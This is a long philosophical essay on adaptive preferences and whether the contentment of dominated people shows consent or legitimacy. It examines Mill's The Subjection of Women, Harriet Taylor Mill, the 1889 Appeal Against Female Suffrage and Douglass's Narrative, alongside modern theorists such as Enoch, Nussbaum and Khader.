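# Contentment under domination and adaptive preferences, from Mill to contemporary feminism

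## What the contentment of the dominated is said to prove

People who live under another person's power often report that they are satisfied with their lives. Philosophers and social scientists have long disagreed about what such reports show. The cases include wives whose husbands had legal authority over them, slaves, and poor women in India who put up with violence at home. The disagreement is partly about the psychological question of how people come to want what they already have, and partly about the moral and political questions of whether their satisfaction is good for them and whether it justifies the power over them. Since the 1980s, much of the debate has used the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences shaped by the limits of what a person can have.

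Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, published an account of the problem in 1845, and John Stuart Mill gave it its classic statement in *The Subjection of Women* (1869). Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, introduced the term "adaptive preference" and analysed it in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the 1980s the economist Amartya Sen cited the same phenomenon as an argument against measuring welfare by happiness, and in 2000 the philosopher Martha Nussbaum made it part of a theory of basic entitlements. Uma Narayan (2002) and Serene Khader (2011) replied that theorists are too quick to treat poor women as dupes. The political scientist James Scott compared many systems of domination in 1990, and Isaiah Berlin (1958) and Philip Pettit (1997) approached the problem through the theory of freedom.

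### The inference

Defenders of a hierarchy seldom spell out how they get from contentment to justification. Mill stated the argument on their behalf: men's rule over women differs from other kinds of rule because "women make no complaint, and are consenting parties to it". (He denied it, pointing to the women who did protest and to what happened to wives who complained.) Written out, the argument runs:

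1. They do not complain, so they are content.
2. They are content, so they consent.
3. They consent, so the power over them is legitimate.
4. They consent, so they are free.

Each step can fail while the others hold. In an invented case, Ana keeps house for a man who owns every cottage in a remote valley. He can dismiss her, evict her or turn away her visitors whenever he likes, and nobody can stop him. In twenty years she has never complained.

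She may be silent because he evicted the last housekeeper who grumbled. She hates the work and counts the years, so step 1 fails.

Or she may be happy. She loves the garden and the man is kind. But she was born in the house, took over her mother's work at fourteen, and has never thought of the arrangement as something she could accept or refuse. Step 2 fails in this case because she has not given anyone permission for anything, just as a person who enjoys a mild climate has not authorised it.

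Suppose instead that at twenty she gladly signed a paper granting him all these powers, because her family owed him money and the alternative was homelessness. This is a kind of consent, but it does little to justify his power over the valley, since that power is what left her with that choice, and so step 3 fails.

In a final version of the case, she has no debt and a good post waiting in town. She understands the contract, which binds her for ten years, and signs it because she prefers the valley. His authority over her may now be legitimate. But he can still turn her visitors away on a whim, and if being free means that nobody has such power over her, then she is less free because she signed, even though she did so willingly.

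Discontent proves no more about consent than contentment does. A tenant with a fair lease may complain every day and still have consented to it.

### The terms

*Contentment* is a person's felt or reported satisfaction with her situation. A report can be false, and contentment that she shows to the powerful without feeling it is *performed*. *Acquiescence* is not resisting or complaining, whatever the reason. The social theorist Steven Lukes (2012) explains why observers struggle to tell contentment from acquiescence. Observers who look for power only in open disputes will find none where nobody disputes anything. If they also look for grievances that the powerful have kept off the agenda, they will find more, but where they find no grievance they cannot tell whether the consensus is genuine. Lukes himself holds that power can also prevent conflict by shaping what people want.

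A *preference* is a ranking of one option above another, and it may include options the person cannot have. Someone can therefore be content and still prefer something else. David Enoch's *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020) mentions research on patients with permanent colostomies. They report higher well-being than they had expected, and higher than patients with temporary colostomies, yet they would still prefer to live without one. Likewise, a wife may be cheerful in an unequal marriage and still prefer an equal one.

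*Consent* is an act or attitude by which a person gives another permission or authority. It is valid only under conditions such as knowledge and a real alternative. In Enoch's example, a victim hands a robber his wallet, even enthusiastically, but this does not make the robber its owner.

*Domination* is being subject to another's power to interfere in one's choices at will, whether or not he uses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives slavery, tyranny and the position of women in patriarchal societies as the standard cases, and adds that domination comes in degrees. Because the definition doesn't depend on how the dominated person feels, a slave who is happy or has a kind master is still dominated.

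*Autonomy* is governing oneself by desires and values that are one's own, but philosophers disagree about what makes them one's own. Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* discusses, shows how much their tests differ. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his job, and tends not to form interests of her own. When she does form them, she counts them as less important than his. On Harry Frankfurt's account, a preference is autonomous if the person wholeheartedly identifies with it, and she seems to. Narayan requires only that the chooser be a normal adult who has no serious impairment and is not being literally coerced, and the wife passes that test too. Susan Babbitt thinks that habitual servility leaves a person without the kind of self that could be autonomous. Marina Oshana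 asks whether the person's circumstances give her actual power over the main decisions of her life. So two theorists can agree on every fact about a contented subordinate and still disagree about whether she is autonomous.

### Why utilitarians and liberals both have a problem

Utilitarians judge policies by their effect on people's welfare, and many of them measure welfare by happiness or by satisfied desires. A policy can do better on such a measure either by improving people's lives or by reducing what they want. Suppose a woman wants ten things and has four of them. If she stops wanting the other six, the unmet share of her desires falls from 60% to zero, though her life has not changed. A theory that counts only satisfied desires gives her a score of four both times, so it records no gain. But it now gives no reason to provide the other six. On that theory, a government with a limited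 budget would do better to spend it on somebody who still had unmet desires.

Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, describes the general worry that deprived people adapt over time and report more well-being than their circumstances warrant. The obvious repair is to count only desires formed with good information and in decent conditions. Enoch doubts that a desire-based theory has much purpose once it is restricted in this way. If desires are like itches, their history is irrelevant, since an itch is a reason to scratch whatever caused it. If they are responses to reasons, their history may well matter, but then the theory relies on a standard of what is worth wanting, and it is unclear what advantage it keeps over a theory that starts from such a standard.

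Liberals can hold that others should defer to an adult's choices without claiming that contentment is good for anyone, because they believe adults should run their own lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes autonomy in this role as the aspect of persons that prevents, or ought to prevent, paternalistic interventions, meaning interference with someone for her own good. Enoch separates two values that the word covers: *sovereignty*, which is having the last word on a matter, and *non-alienation*, which is living by one's own deep commitments. Protecting one usually protects the other, but not in one of his examples, where a woman who has grown up with unjust norms starves herself so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. Stopping her might well violate her sovereignty, but leaving her alone does not secure non-alienation,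 because she has the commitment only as a result of the injustice done to her.

Enoch's example of a liberal who overlooks this is Mill himself, ten years before *The Subjection of Women*. In 1859 Mill strongly denounced Mormon polygamy but ruled out forcible state intervention because the women had entered it voluntarily. Enoch allows a kinder reading, on which Mill's point was that being one of several wives may be a woman's best option in a world that teaches her she must marry. The tension is sharpest for liberal feminists, who, as Anabella Di Tullio observes in *Entre la libertad de elección y las preferencias adaptativas* (2021), are especially committed to free individual choice but also hold that people in subordinate positions adapt their preferences to subordination.

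### Five questions

The cases philosophers discuss under this heading differ a good deal, and five questions distinguish them. The answer to one question rarely determines the answer to the next.

1. *Is the contentment felt or performed?* Scott maintains that slaves, serfs and prisoners dissemble in order to survive, and voice their dissent out of the master's hearing. Where he is right there is no contentment to explain, only acquiescence and acting.

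2. *What produced it?* Some people are content because they tried a thing and liked it. Others drop a wish because they cannot have it, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes out of his reach are sour. Others again have simply taken the best of a bad set of options and changed no preference at all. Enoch's way of telling these last two apart is to ask what the preference is a preference *over*. A woman who would rather be a man's third wife than stay single in her community may have adapted to nothing. If she would rather be a third wife than live as an equal in a society that allowed it, adaptation is a more plausible explanation. One difficulty will not go away. Lukes describes Michel Foucault's view that power forms everybody's character, by making people willing to live up to norms of sanity, health and propriety. If that is even roughly true, the bare fact that power helped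 to form a desire cannot discredit it, and a critic has to show what was wrong with the particular way it did so.

3. *Is the preference bad for the person, and by whose standard?* Elster's theory concerns only the process by which a preference forms. Khader's definition also requires that the preference conflict with the person's basic *flourishing*, that is, living well as a human being by a standard other than her present desires. An example from the philosopher Jean Hampton, which Di Tullio retells, shows what is awkward about such standards. Hampton knew of a housewife, whom she calls Terry, with two difficult small children and a husband who worked long hours at a law firm. Terry was visibly exhausted during a pregnancy with twins; one twin died and the other was born three months early. Hampton blamed the husband. A week later the friend she had been talking to telephoned to object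 that the marriage was a good one, and that women like Terry and herself, unlike Hampton, accepted that the children and the housework were mostly their job. Hampton concluded that Terry's preferences were not truly her own, since they conflicted with her objective needs. Di Tullio replies that hardly any woman's preferences would pass so demanding a test, and asks from what position, free of social pressure, anyone could apply it.

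4. *Does it make her free?* If freedom is *non-interference*, meaning that nobody obstructs one's options, then a subject whose master leaves her alone is free. If it is *non-domination*, meaning that nobody has the unchecked power to obstruct them, she is unfree however she feels. A view on which freedom is just doing what one wants has the odd result that she can liberate herself by wanting less.

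5. *Does it amount to consent?* Enoch points out that consent is usually contrastive: a person agrees to one thing rather than another. The third wife may have agreed to marry rather than stay single. She did not agree to have only those two options, and whoever restricted them cannot cite her wedding in his defence.

### The dilemma

Anyone who hears a dominated person say she is content has to decide how much weight to give her statement, and there is a serious drawback either way.

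If we accept a dominated person's report that she is content as a verdict on her situation, we risk endorsing an injustice. Worse, the evidence in favour of a system of domination would grow stronger as the domination became more thorough, and a regime that had frightened or schooled all its subjects into satisfaction would be rated perfect. Di Tullio quotes Nussbaum's related point that a policy approach that relies on people's preferences will generally reinforce inequalities, especially those so entrenched that they have entered people's own desires.

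If we discount the report, we tell an adult that she does not know her own mind, and we will mostly be telling this to people whose word already counts for little. We may also make it easier for others to overrule them, because if autonomy protects a person from being overruled, a theory on which oppression destroys autonomy takes that protection away from the oppressed in particular. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, argues that theories which make autonomy depend on decent social conditions yield perverse conclusions when they also use autonomy to set limits to paternalism. Nussbaum admits that her list of central capabilities (real opportunities to do or be something) conflicts with many preferences that women seem to have about their own lives. Part of her answer is that governments should aim to secure the opportunity and let each woman decide whether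 to use it.

Enoch thinks the charge of insult is mistaken, because calling a preference less than autonomous criticises the situation that produced it and leaves the woman's agency intact. He does accept what he calls a dangerous conclusion: where injustice has shaped a choice, the usual autonomy-based reason against interfering with it weakens, perhaps to nothing. He adds that this is no reason *for* interfering. Interventions often fail and cost a great deal, and outsiders find it very hard to tell an adapted preference from a sensible bargain. These cautions are sound but practical, and they will do little to restrain an official who is confident of his own judgement. The larger part of the objection, the worry about interference, is therefore only partly answered.

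How often the dilemma arises depends on how common adaptation is, and the evidence on this is mixed. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's analysis of the 1970 British Cohort Study, in which past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education did so. She also cites David Clark, who concluded in 2009 that evidence from development studies gives the adaptation argument only limited support.

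A report of contentment need not be accepted or rejected whole, which weakens the dilemma. A woman can be the best authority on how she feels, even though her feeling does not settle whether she ever agreed to anything. Khader's own proposal is related, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* describes it. She treats oppressed people as agents who choose reasonably among the options they have, and she thinks the problem is that some of those choices do not lead to flourishing lives.

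## Mill on the wives who made no complaint

In the first chapter of *The Subjection of Women*, John Stuart Mill gives two explanations for the silence of English wives, though he does not always distinguish them. Some wives wanted more than they dared to ask for. Others had grown up learning not to want more, and only they were content.

In his second chapter, Mill describes the severe law that governed English wives in the 1860s. A wife could acquire property only for her husband, and their children were legally his. If she left, he could force her to return, or let her go and seize whatever she earned. She could not divorce him for cruelty, however extreme, unless he had also committed adultery. Mill adds that most husbands treated their wives far better than the law required, so many wives never experienced the worst it permitted.

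The objection that women "make no complaint" comes a little before the middle of chapter 1. By then Mill has argued that men's rule over women began in physical force, and that no society chose it after trying the alternatives. A defender of this rule can grant the history and still say it no longer matters, because women now accept the arrangement. Mill gives five replies to this objection.

### The replies

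Many women did complain. Growing numbers had published protests, thousands had petitioned Parliament for the vote, and others were pressing for a better education and for entry to the professions. Mill mentions similar movements in the United States, France, Italy, Switzerland and Russia. These examples refute the claim that no woman objects, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that most women don't, and Mill never says that the protesters were a majority. Two years earlier, he had proposed votes for women in a speech to the House of Commons, which the Journal of Liberal History reprints as *John Stuart Mill on votes for women*. There he conceded that women "do not hold great meetings in the Parks, or demonstrations at Islington".

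The second reply concerns unspoken wishes. Mill says nobody can know how many women silently cherish the same hopes, and that many more would cherish them if they had not learned to repress them as improper. Women who never formed these hopes may be sincere when they say they are satisfied. Mill has a good argument that other women hide theirs. He told the Commons that a man who puts leading questions to the ladies of his family will not hear their real opinions. A woman loses little by disclaiming what nobody is offering her, and she may suffer for displeasing him. For the women who never formed the hopes, he refers only to "abundant tokens" and doesn't list them.

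Mill calls it a political law of nature that people under an ancient power "never begin by complaining of the power itself, but only of its oppressive exercise". When Simon de Montfort summoned the commons to Parliament in the thirteenth century, they wanted relief from arbitrary taxes and from the king's officers. None of them imagined forming and dismissing ministries. Many wives complained of ill-treatment, and on this view they were at the first stage of a longer process. The philosopher Tim Beaumont (2019), in *Mill and Pettit on Freedom, Domination, and Freedom-as-Domination*, cites the passage as evidence that Mill objected to despotic power as well as to its use. He adds that Philip Pettit, who once accused Mill of missing this point, now concedes that Mill made it in *The Subjection of Women*.

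This is shaky as a law of nature. Mill supports it with two or three cases from medieval history, all chosen because the later stage did arrive. People also complain of abuses when they accept the office and want somebody better in it. A parishioner who denounces a drunken priest may still accept the priesthood. So a wife's complaint that her husband beats her shows that she rejects the beating, but not whether she accepts husbands' authority.

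The fourth reply is that complaining was dangerous. If a court found that a man had assaulted his wife, she went home to live under his physical power again, which happened to no other adult victim. Wives therefore hardly ever used the laws meant to protect them, and those who did then disclosed as little as possible and begged for his release. Mill concludes in chapter 2 that unless a conviction, or at least a second one, entitles the wife to a divorce or a judicial separation, prosecutions will fail "for want of a prosecutor, or for want of a witness". This is the best supported of the five replies, because it depends on how the law worked and not on what women secretly thought. However, it explains silence about violence much better than silence about the vote.

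Mill also argues that wives are poorly placed to act together. A wife lives under her master's eye, is closer to him than to any other woman, and has no means of combining with others against him. She also usually has more to lose than other rebels, since she depends on his goodwill for most of her comforts. Mill describes her as living in "a chronic state of bribery and intimidation combined". Discontent could therefore be common among wives without producing a movement.

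### How girls learned to be willing

Everything so far could be true of wives who resent their position and keep quiet. Mill's fifth reply concerns wives who do not resent it. Masters of other slaves, Mill says, rely on fear to get obedience, but a husband also wants affection. (The contrast is too sharp, since slaveholders also liked to hear professions of loyalty.) A husband wants "not a forced slave but a willing one", and fear cannot produce that, so men "turned the whole force of education to effect their purpose".

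The training starts by teaching boys to admire self-will and self-control, and girls to admire submission. Moralists tell a girl that it is her duty to live for others, and sentimental writers tell her that it is her nature. She may have a life of her own only in her affections, which she may give only to her husband and children.

Girls might have ignored these lessons if three facts had not given them a reason to take them to heart. The sexes are naturally attracted to each other, a wife depends on her husband's gift or will for every privilege and pleasure, and she can generally obtain social standing, and anything else an ambitious person pursues, only through him. Dependence alone would give her the motives of a servant, who has to please her employer but can despise him. When she is also attracted to the man she depends on and can gain social standing only through him, pleasing him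 becomes the way to get nearly everything she could want. Mill says it would be a miracle if being attractive to men had not become the "polar star" of girls' education.

Men then used this influence to teach women that being meek and surrendering their will to a man were essential to being sexually attractive. After that, nobody needs to threaten them, because a girl who wants love, comfort and some standing has good reason to be submissive and will work at it.

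This is Mill's explanation of the wife's contentment, and it differs from simple resignation. She has worked for something and perhaps got it, rather than given up on something she wanted and could not get. It also explains why acting and feeling are hard to separate in her case. A young woman who first shows men the character they like, and whom they reward for it over many years, may end up having that character. Mill doesn't say when this happens. She may not know either, since he remarks that anyone who looks up to another person has "an unconscious tendency to show only the best side".

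To show how much such training could do, Mill imagines it applied to men. In his example, every young plebeian in Rome grows up with one aim, to win the personal favour of some patrician. The prize is to live in the patrician's house and have a share of his affection, and the most gifted can hope for the best patricians. A "wall of brass" then shuts the winner off from every interest that does not centre on his patron. Mill thinks that plebeians and patricians would by now differ as much as women and men do, and that all but a few thinkers would believe the difference to be a fact of human nature.

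Plebeians and patricians are the same sort of people, so in this story the training must account for the whole difference between them. The story is meant to show that such training would be enough to produce what we see in wives. Its outcome is Mill's guess, though a plausible one. The story can't show that training did produce what we see, but Mill needs only the weaker conclusion. If a society that trained its girls this way would be full of willing wives whether or not willingness came naturally to them, then the willingness of wives is almost no evidence about their nature.

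### The nature nobody has seen

Mill goes further and denies that anyone knows, or can know, the nature of the two sexes while people have seen them only in their present relation. He compares women to a tree kept half in a vapour bath and half in the snow. Some shoots grow luxuriantly in the heat, others wither, and men lazily suppose that the tree "grows of itself" into the shape they have given it. Differences between the sexes could be called natural only if education and circumstances could not explain them, and nobody has worked out which those are.

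Mill thinks little can be learned about women from their own testimony, because they had given little and that little was "mostly suborned". A husband does not learn much more, because he has usually studied only one woman, and she has learned to show him only what is agreeable to him. Mill compares him to a father who loves his son but has no idea of the side of him that his friends know. Mill thinks people hardly ever know each other thoroughly unless they are equals as well as intimates.

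If, as Mill argues, nobody knows what women are like apart from their training, then nobody knows that untrained women would want equality. Yet he says that no dependent class has had its character "so entirely distorted from its natural proportions", which he could know only if he knew the natural proportions. He also thinks it probable that few women capable of anything else would choose marriage on the existing terms if they had other respectable ways to live. If women's nature is unknown, Mill can say that their acceptance is no evidence for the arrangement, but he can't say what they would prefer instead.

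Mill says we do not need to know women's nature, because the question "rests with women themselves", who can settle it by trying things. He reasons that there is no point in forbidding women to do what they cannot do by nature, and that competition will exclude them from what they do less well than men. His argument requires only that women have not yet been free to try, which would be true even if every wife in England was happy.

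### The bride's "yes"

A wife had consented in at least one sense, by saying the words at the altar. Mill traces the history of this consent in chapter 2. Fathers once sold their daughters or gave them in marriage as they pleased. The Church, which he credits with a better morality, required a formal "yes" from the bride. But nothing showed that she gave it freely, because a girl could hardly refuse if her father persisted, except perhaps by taking monastic vows.

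By 1869 an English father could no longer dispose of his daughter like this, and Mill objects instead to how few options a Victorian bride had and what her consent committed her to. Society had closed nearly every other occupation to her, which made marriage a Hobson's choice, "that or none". She vowed to obey for life, the law held her to it, and she could try only once. Mill observes that if a woman's whole prospects depend on finding a good master, it would seem fair to let her change masters until she finds one. He insists that he is not recommending this, and that the liberty to choose one's servitude would be "a most insufficient" relief.

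Like the third wife in Enoch's example, the bride may have chosen freely among her options, but nobody asked her whether husbands should own their wives' earnings.

The affection that followed does not make up for the missing consent either. Mill does not doubt that wives are often devoted to their husbands, or that there may be great happiness under the absolute government of a good man, but he says that exactly as much is true of domestic slavery. During the proscriptions of the Roman civil wars, when the victors published lists of enemies to be killed, wives and slaves were heroically loyal while sons very commonly turned traitor. Human beings seem to feel their most intense gratitude towards someone who could crush them and refrains. If so, warm feeling towards a master is partly an effect of how much power he has, and it would be perverse to use it to justify that power.

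### Harriet Taylor Mill's version

Harriet Taylor Mill had made much of the same argument eighteen years earlier, in an essay published in the *Westminster Review* in July 1851, the year she married Mill. A women's rights convention at Worcester, Massachusetts, prompted the essay. Its authorship is uncertain. Taylor Mill and Mill, *The Enfranchisement of Women*, an online edition under both their names, describes it as apparently a joint effort, but other editions credit her alone.

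In *Enfranchisement of Women*, Taylor Mill says that European men secured their dominion "by sedulous inculcation on the mind" rather than by blows or by locks and bars. She argues that the powerful get their subjects to adopt as virtues the qualities that suit the powerful. Just as kings had once persuaded the world that a subject's highest virtue was loyalty to kings, men had persuaded it that a woman's was loyalty to men.

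Taylor Mill then takes up the objection that women do not desire emancipation. She first answers that Asian women take pride in their seclusion and are astonished at women who go unveiled, so if contentment justifies the position of Englishwomen, it justifies seclusion too. The argument works against a Victorian reader who already thought seclusion degrading. But it rests on a sweeping claim about what the women of a whole continent felt, and she was no better placed to make it than her opponents were to speak for the women of England.

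Harriet Taylor Mill argued that if women naturally preferred dependence, the law would not need to enforce it, since no legislator has yet thought it necessary to compel people to follow their inclinations. Barring women from other occupations suggests that the people who defend the ban do not believe in the preference they cite. John Stuart Mill later developed this argument by comparing the ban to naval impressment. Defenders of the press gang said that the country needed sailors and that men would not volunteer. Mill answered that the country should pay sailors what their labour was worth. Likewise, if men really thought that wives had a good bargain, they would not need to shut women out of everything else.

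A defender could correctly answer that a ban may be aimed at a few exceptions while most women are happy to comply. But this undermines the case for the ban, because such a law does nothing for the contented majority and harms only the women who were never content.

She also has more to say than Mill about women who are being prudent, like tenants who vote against their own interests to please a landlord. She says that "There is no complaint" is usually false, and that where it is true, it is because people seldom complain aloud without some hope of success. She also noticed that the powerful resent complaints of misuse less than protests against the power itself. This gives people a motive to complain of misuse first, a sequence that Mill would later call a law of nature. The literary women of England, who loudly declared themselves satisfied, depended on men's opinion for their sales as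 well as their social position. They hoped that if they submitted on this subject, men would forgive any strength or high spirit their books showed on others.

On her account, then, much of the contentment is performed. This is easier to check than the theory of character, because a woman who is hiding a wish can confirm it once it is safe to speak. If her upbringing prevented the wish from forming, she may never be able to confirm that she would have had it.

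### Can anything count against the argument?

Mill counts women's protests as evidence that women want equality, but he does not count other women's silence as evidence that they don't. This asymmetry is partly justified, even though it seems to let no evidence count against him. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much of it is justified.

Suppose we start with even odds that most women want equality. Protest is so risky that the chance of a large public movement is only 10% if they do, and 1% if they don't. Seeing a movement would raise the probability that most women want equality from 50% to about 91%, while seeing none would lower it only to about 48%. Protest can therefore be strong evidence even when silence is very weak evidence. Silence is still some evidence, because if seeing protest would raise our confidence, not seeing it must lower it at least slightly.

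How much to discount the wives' silence also depends on how dangerous it is to speak. If complaint were safe enough that a discontented population would protest 80% of the time, continued silence would lower the probability of discontent to about 17%. Evidence could therefore count against Mill's argument. He explains the silence by conditions that anyone can inspect, such as how the courts treat a beaten wife or whether a woman can earn a living. If those conditions improved and women still didn't ask for equality, his argument would be weaker.

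The theory of character is harder to defend, particularly as Mill put it to the Commons. If women did not want the vote, as some people said, he thought it would only prove that "the opiate still benumbs their mind and conscience". He treats the absence of a wish as proof that somebody has suppressed it, so he can count women as evidence for his theory whether or not they want the vote. Taylor Mill comes close to the same mistake when she says that the objector never knew a woman who did not desire equality for herself, "or would not". As stated, these claims are unfalsifiable. Mill's next sentence, however, makes the factual claim that great numbers of women do want the vote.

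He could reply that what girls are visibly taught is independent evidence of the opiate, but this isn't sufficient either. Mill's own father started him on Greek at the age of three and brought him up to be a follower of Jeremy Bentham, and no one thinks this refutes utilitarianism. Most people hold most of their convictions because someone taught them. To discredit a belief, we need to find something wrong with the teaching, and the best candidate in Mill and Taylor Mill is that the teachers benefited from it. Men chose which parts of women's character to cultivate "for the benefit and pleasure of their masters". That is a good reason to be suspicious, but it doesn't show that the pupil would think otherwise if someone disinterested had taught her.

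Suffragists proposed a further test, which was to see what women thought of a reform after it passed. In 1889 the Women's Suffrage Journal predicted that women who opposed the vote would approve of it once they had it, as they already approved of earlier reforms. The American suffragist Alice Stone Blackwell (1912), in *Women Do Not Want It*, pointed out that everybody accepted the past half century of changes to the laws on women, and that none of them would have happened if legislators had waited for most women to ask.

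This prediction is a poor test. Taylor Mill herself speaks of the "pliability of human nature", which adapts even to the worst circumstances. People who adapt to whatever exists will approve of the old law under the old law and the new law under the new, so their later approval proves no more than their earlier contentment did. A fairer test would ask people who had lived under both arrangements and could return to either. Mill relies on judges of that kind in *Utilitarianism*, where he ranks pleasures by the preferences of people who know both. There were no such judges of marriage in 1869, and Mill himself says that experience cannot decide between two courses when there has been experience of only one.

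### The women who argued against the vote

The awkward case for Mill came sixteen years after his death, in June 1889, when the monthly review *The Nineteenth Century* published a protest under the name of the novelist Mary Ward, who wrote as Mrs Humphry Ward. A partisan newspaper item, *Advocates of Female Suffrage* (1889), reported 104 signatures. The signatories were educated women who publicly gave reasons for their position, rather than simply reporting that they felt content.

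Ward and her fellow signatories to *An Appeal Against Female Suffrage* want "the fullest possible development of the powers, energies, and education of women". They welcome women as voters for, and members of, school boards and the boards that administered poor relief, but they oppose giving women the parliamentary vote. They argue that men should direct the army, the navy, the mines, the railways and the merchant fleet because men do the work in them. Women's normal experience, they say, cannot equip them to judge foreign or colonial policy soundly, and pursuing "mere outward equality" leads them into rivalry with men and away from their own mission. They also claim that emancipation has now reached the limits set by women's physical constitution and by the permanent difference between the occupations of the sexes.

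More than two thousand women who supported the vote signed a counter-declaration. According to the Women's Suffrage Journal, the *Fortnightly Review* had room for only about six hundred of the names, including over eighty university graduates and certificated students and some 180 women artisans. The organisers said they had aimed for a representative list rather than a long one. The two lists do show that educated women disagreed about the vote, but the counter-declaration was no more a sample of Englishwomen than Ward's list was, because the organisers had collected names by circulating a form to likely supporters. The Spectator's *The Women's Protest Against Women's Suffrage* (1889), which was delighted with the Appeal, admitted to "very little knowledge indeed" of the political leanings of cooks, housemaids and working women.

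Anyone who wanted to dismiss Ward could use Taylor Mill's explanation of literary women, and the newspaper item similarly described the 104 as "mostly distinguished as the wives of their husbands". That may have been true, but a speaker's motive bears on her sincerity, and the Appeal consists of arguments, which are good or bad whoever signs them. Suspicion of wives would also apply to the other side, whose printed list had a separate group for clergymen's wives, headed by the wives of the two archbishops.

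The arguments are weak in a way that Mill had anticipated. Very few of the labourers and artisans who had the vote in 1889 knew anything about colonial policy. Mill had told the Commons that political freedom means the control of those who make politics their business by those who do not, and that the essence of constitutional liberty is that men come "from their looms and their forges" to decide. The supposedly natural limits also fell exactly where the law stood in 1889, just after the reforms that the signatories welcomed. A similar appeal a generation earlier might have drawn the limit at school boards. This coincidence is some evidence that the signatories' sense of what was natural had followed the law, as Mill said such feelings do, and it is much better evidence than the mere fact that they disagreed with him.

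Another reply holds whether or not the vote is worth having. Ward could stay at home if she preferred not to vote, but the Appeal argued for keeping the vote from all women, including the two thousand who soon declared that they wanted it. Taylor Mill denies that any portion of humanity, or any individual, may decide for another what is and is not their "proper sphere". A woman may be able to consent to her own exclusion, but not to somebody else's. This limits what a majority's contentment could justify, even if it were entirely genuine.

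### Taking off the fetters

A woman who really does not want the reform may still feel that Mill is improving her against her will. In *On Liberty* (1859), he had held that society may use power over adults against their will only to prevent harm to others, and that their own good is not a sufficient reason. *The Subjection of Women* states a similar rule, that regulating matters in which the individual is the person directly interested is sure to do harm unless it protects the rights of others.

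The reforms Mill wanted do not break his rule against coercing people for their own good. A wife with a vote, her own property and the right to leave may still obey her husband every day if she likes. Her husband loses the power to call on the law to make her obey, and he loses it for her sake rather than his own. The hard case is a woman who wants to make a vow of obedience that she cannot later take back. *On Liberty* argues that the law should not enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all future use of it. Mill doesn't cite the passage when he discusses the marriage vow, but a lifelong promise of obedience under English law was close to such a contract.

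David Enoch holds Mill's tolerance of Mormon polygamy against him, but Mill tolerated it only on the condition that the community allow anyone dissatisfied with its ways perfect freedom to depart. The English wife in chapter 2 of *The Subjection of Women* lacks that freedom, since her husband can compel her to return. On this point the two books are more consistent than they look. But *On Liberty* lacks the other book's account of how women are trained. A woman may be free to leave and never think of it, and the rule against paternalism implies only that we should leave her alone.

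In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill had already answered the worst charge against women voters, that they would vote as their male relations told them to. "If it be so, so let it be," he wrote. Taking off people's fetters does them good, he said, "even if they do not desire to walk". Once women had the vote, he argued, the law would no longer declare them incapable of an opinion. A wife would have something to bestow that her male relatives wanted and could not exact from her, and her husband would have to discuss politics with her. In 1867 he went further and said that if only one woman in 20,000 used the vote, being declared capable of it "would be a boon to all women".

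Mill's claim that men could not exact the votes of their female relatives was doubtful when he made it in 1861. English electors still voted in public, so a husband could have found out how his wife voted. Mill defends open voting in the same book, but the secret ballot, introduced in 1872, would have made his argument much stronger.

The Spectator made a different objection, that the reform would harm women who did not want the vote. Conservative-minded women would be the likeliest to stay at home, "feminine revolutionists" would vote to the last woman, and men would stop listening to the gentle influence that the rest of the sex now enjoyed. In the Commons speech Mill had assumed that women who did not care would either abstain or copy their male relatives, and that this would do no harm because it would affect all classes about equally. The Spectator argued that abstention would not be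 equal among *opinions*. Mill had no reply to that, but he did have one about influence. Rich people have a great deal of indirect influence, and nobody takes away their votes because of it. He compared a wife's influence over her husband's vote to that of a royal favourite on the back stairs, who has power and answers to no one for it.

A utilitarian who counted only satisfied desires could not say that a restriction should be lifted for a woman who has no wish to do what it forbids. Mill also cares about the growth of people's faculties, and thinks that being declared legally incapable stunts that growth whether or not they notice. Readers who reject this view of the good life can still accept his argument in the same chapter that people need political rights "in order that they may not be misgoverned". A contented person can need that protection as much as anyone. A wife might be content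 because her husband was kind, but under the law of the 1860s he could leave a will naming someone else as guardian of her children, and her contentment would have been no defence.

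## Douglass and Scott on slaves who said they were content

Mill thought wives kept quiet partly because complaining brought them more ill-treatment. Frederick Douglass had described the same fear among Maryland slaves a generation earlier, and had kept quiet himself. *Narrative of the Life of Frederick Douglass, an American Slave* tells of Colonel Lloyd, a planter who reputedly owned a thousand slaves. Lloyd did not know them all by sight, and not all the slaves on his outlying farms knew him. One day he met a black man on the road who said he belonged to Colonel Lloyd. Lloyd asked how the colonel treated him. The man said the colonel treated him badly and worked him too hard, but gave him enough to eat, such as it was. Two or three weeks later, the overseer told the man that Lloyd was selling him to a Georgia trader for finding fault with his master. He was chained at once and taken from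 his family for good.

Douglass had only heard this story, and he doesn't name the man. But it could keep other slaves quiet as long as they believed it, whether or not it was accurate. Slaveholders also sent spies among their slaves to find out what they thought, so a slave could never be sure that a friendly stranger wasn't a spy. Douglass says that partly for such reasons, slaves "almost universally say they are contented, and that their masters are kind". If nearly every slave gives this answer whatever he feels, a visitor learns nothing from it, however many times he hears it.

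Not all of these answers were lies. People had often asked Douglass whether his master was kind, and he could not remember ever saying no. He didn't consider this absolutely false, because he was comparing his master with the slaveholders nearby. The comparison was true, but a visitor from Boston would have mistaken it for praise.

Douglass also describes slaves who boasted about their masters when they had no need to. When Lloyd's slaves met those of a neighbour, Jacob Jepson, they argued over whose master was better. Lloyd's slaves said that he could buy and sell Jepson, Jepson's slaves said that he could whip Lloyd, and the argument usually ended in a fight. Douglass thought they felt that their masters' greatness passed to them. Yet the same people cursed their masters when nobody was making comparisons. The same person could be proud of a master and also hate him, and a survey with a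 single question would have recorded only the pride or only the hatred.

### The thoughtless slave

In chapter 10 Douglass makes a similar-sounding claim, that "to make a contented slave, it is necessary to make a thoughtless one". This slave's master has darkened his mind until he can see no inconsistency in slavery and feels that it is right. He would sincerely say he was content, even in private to a friend he trusted.

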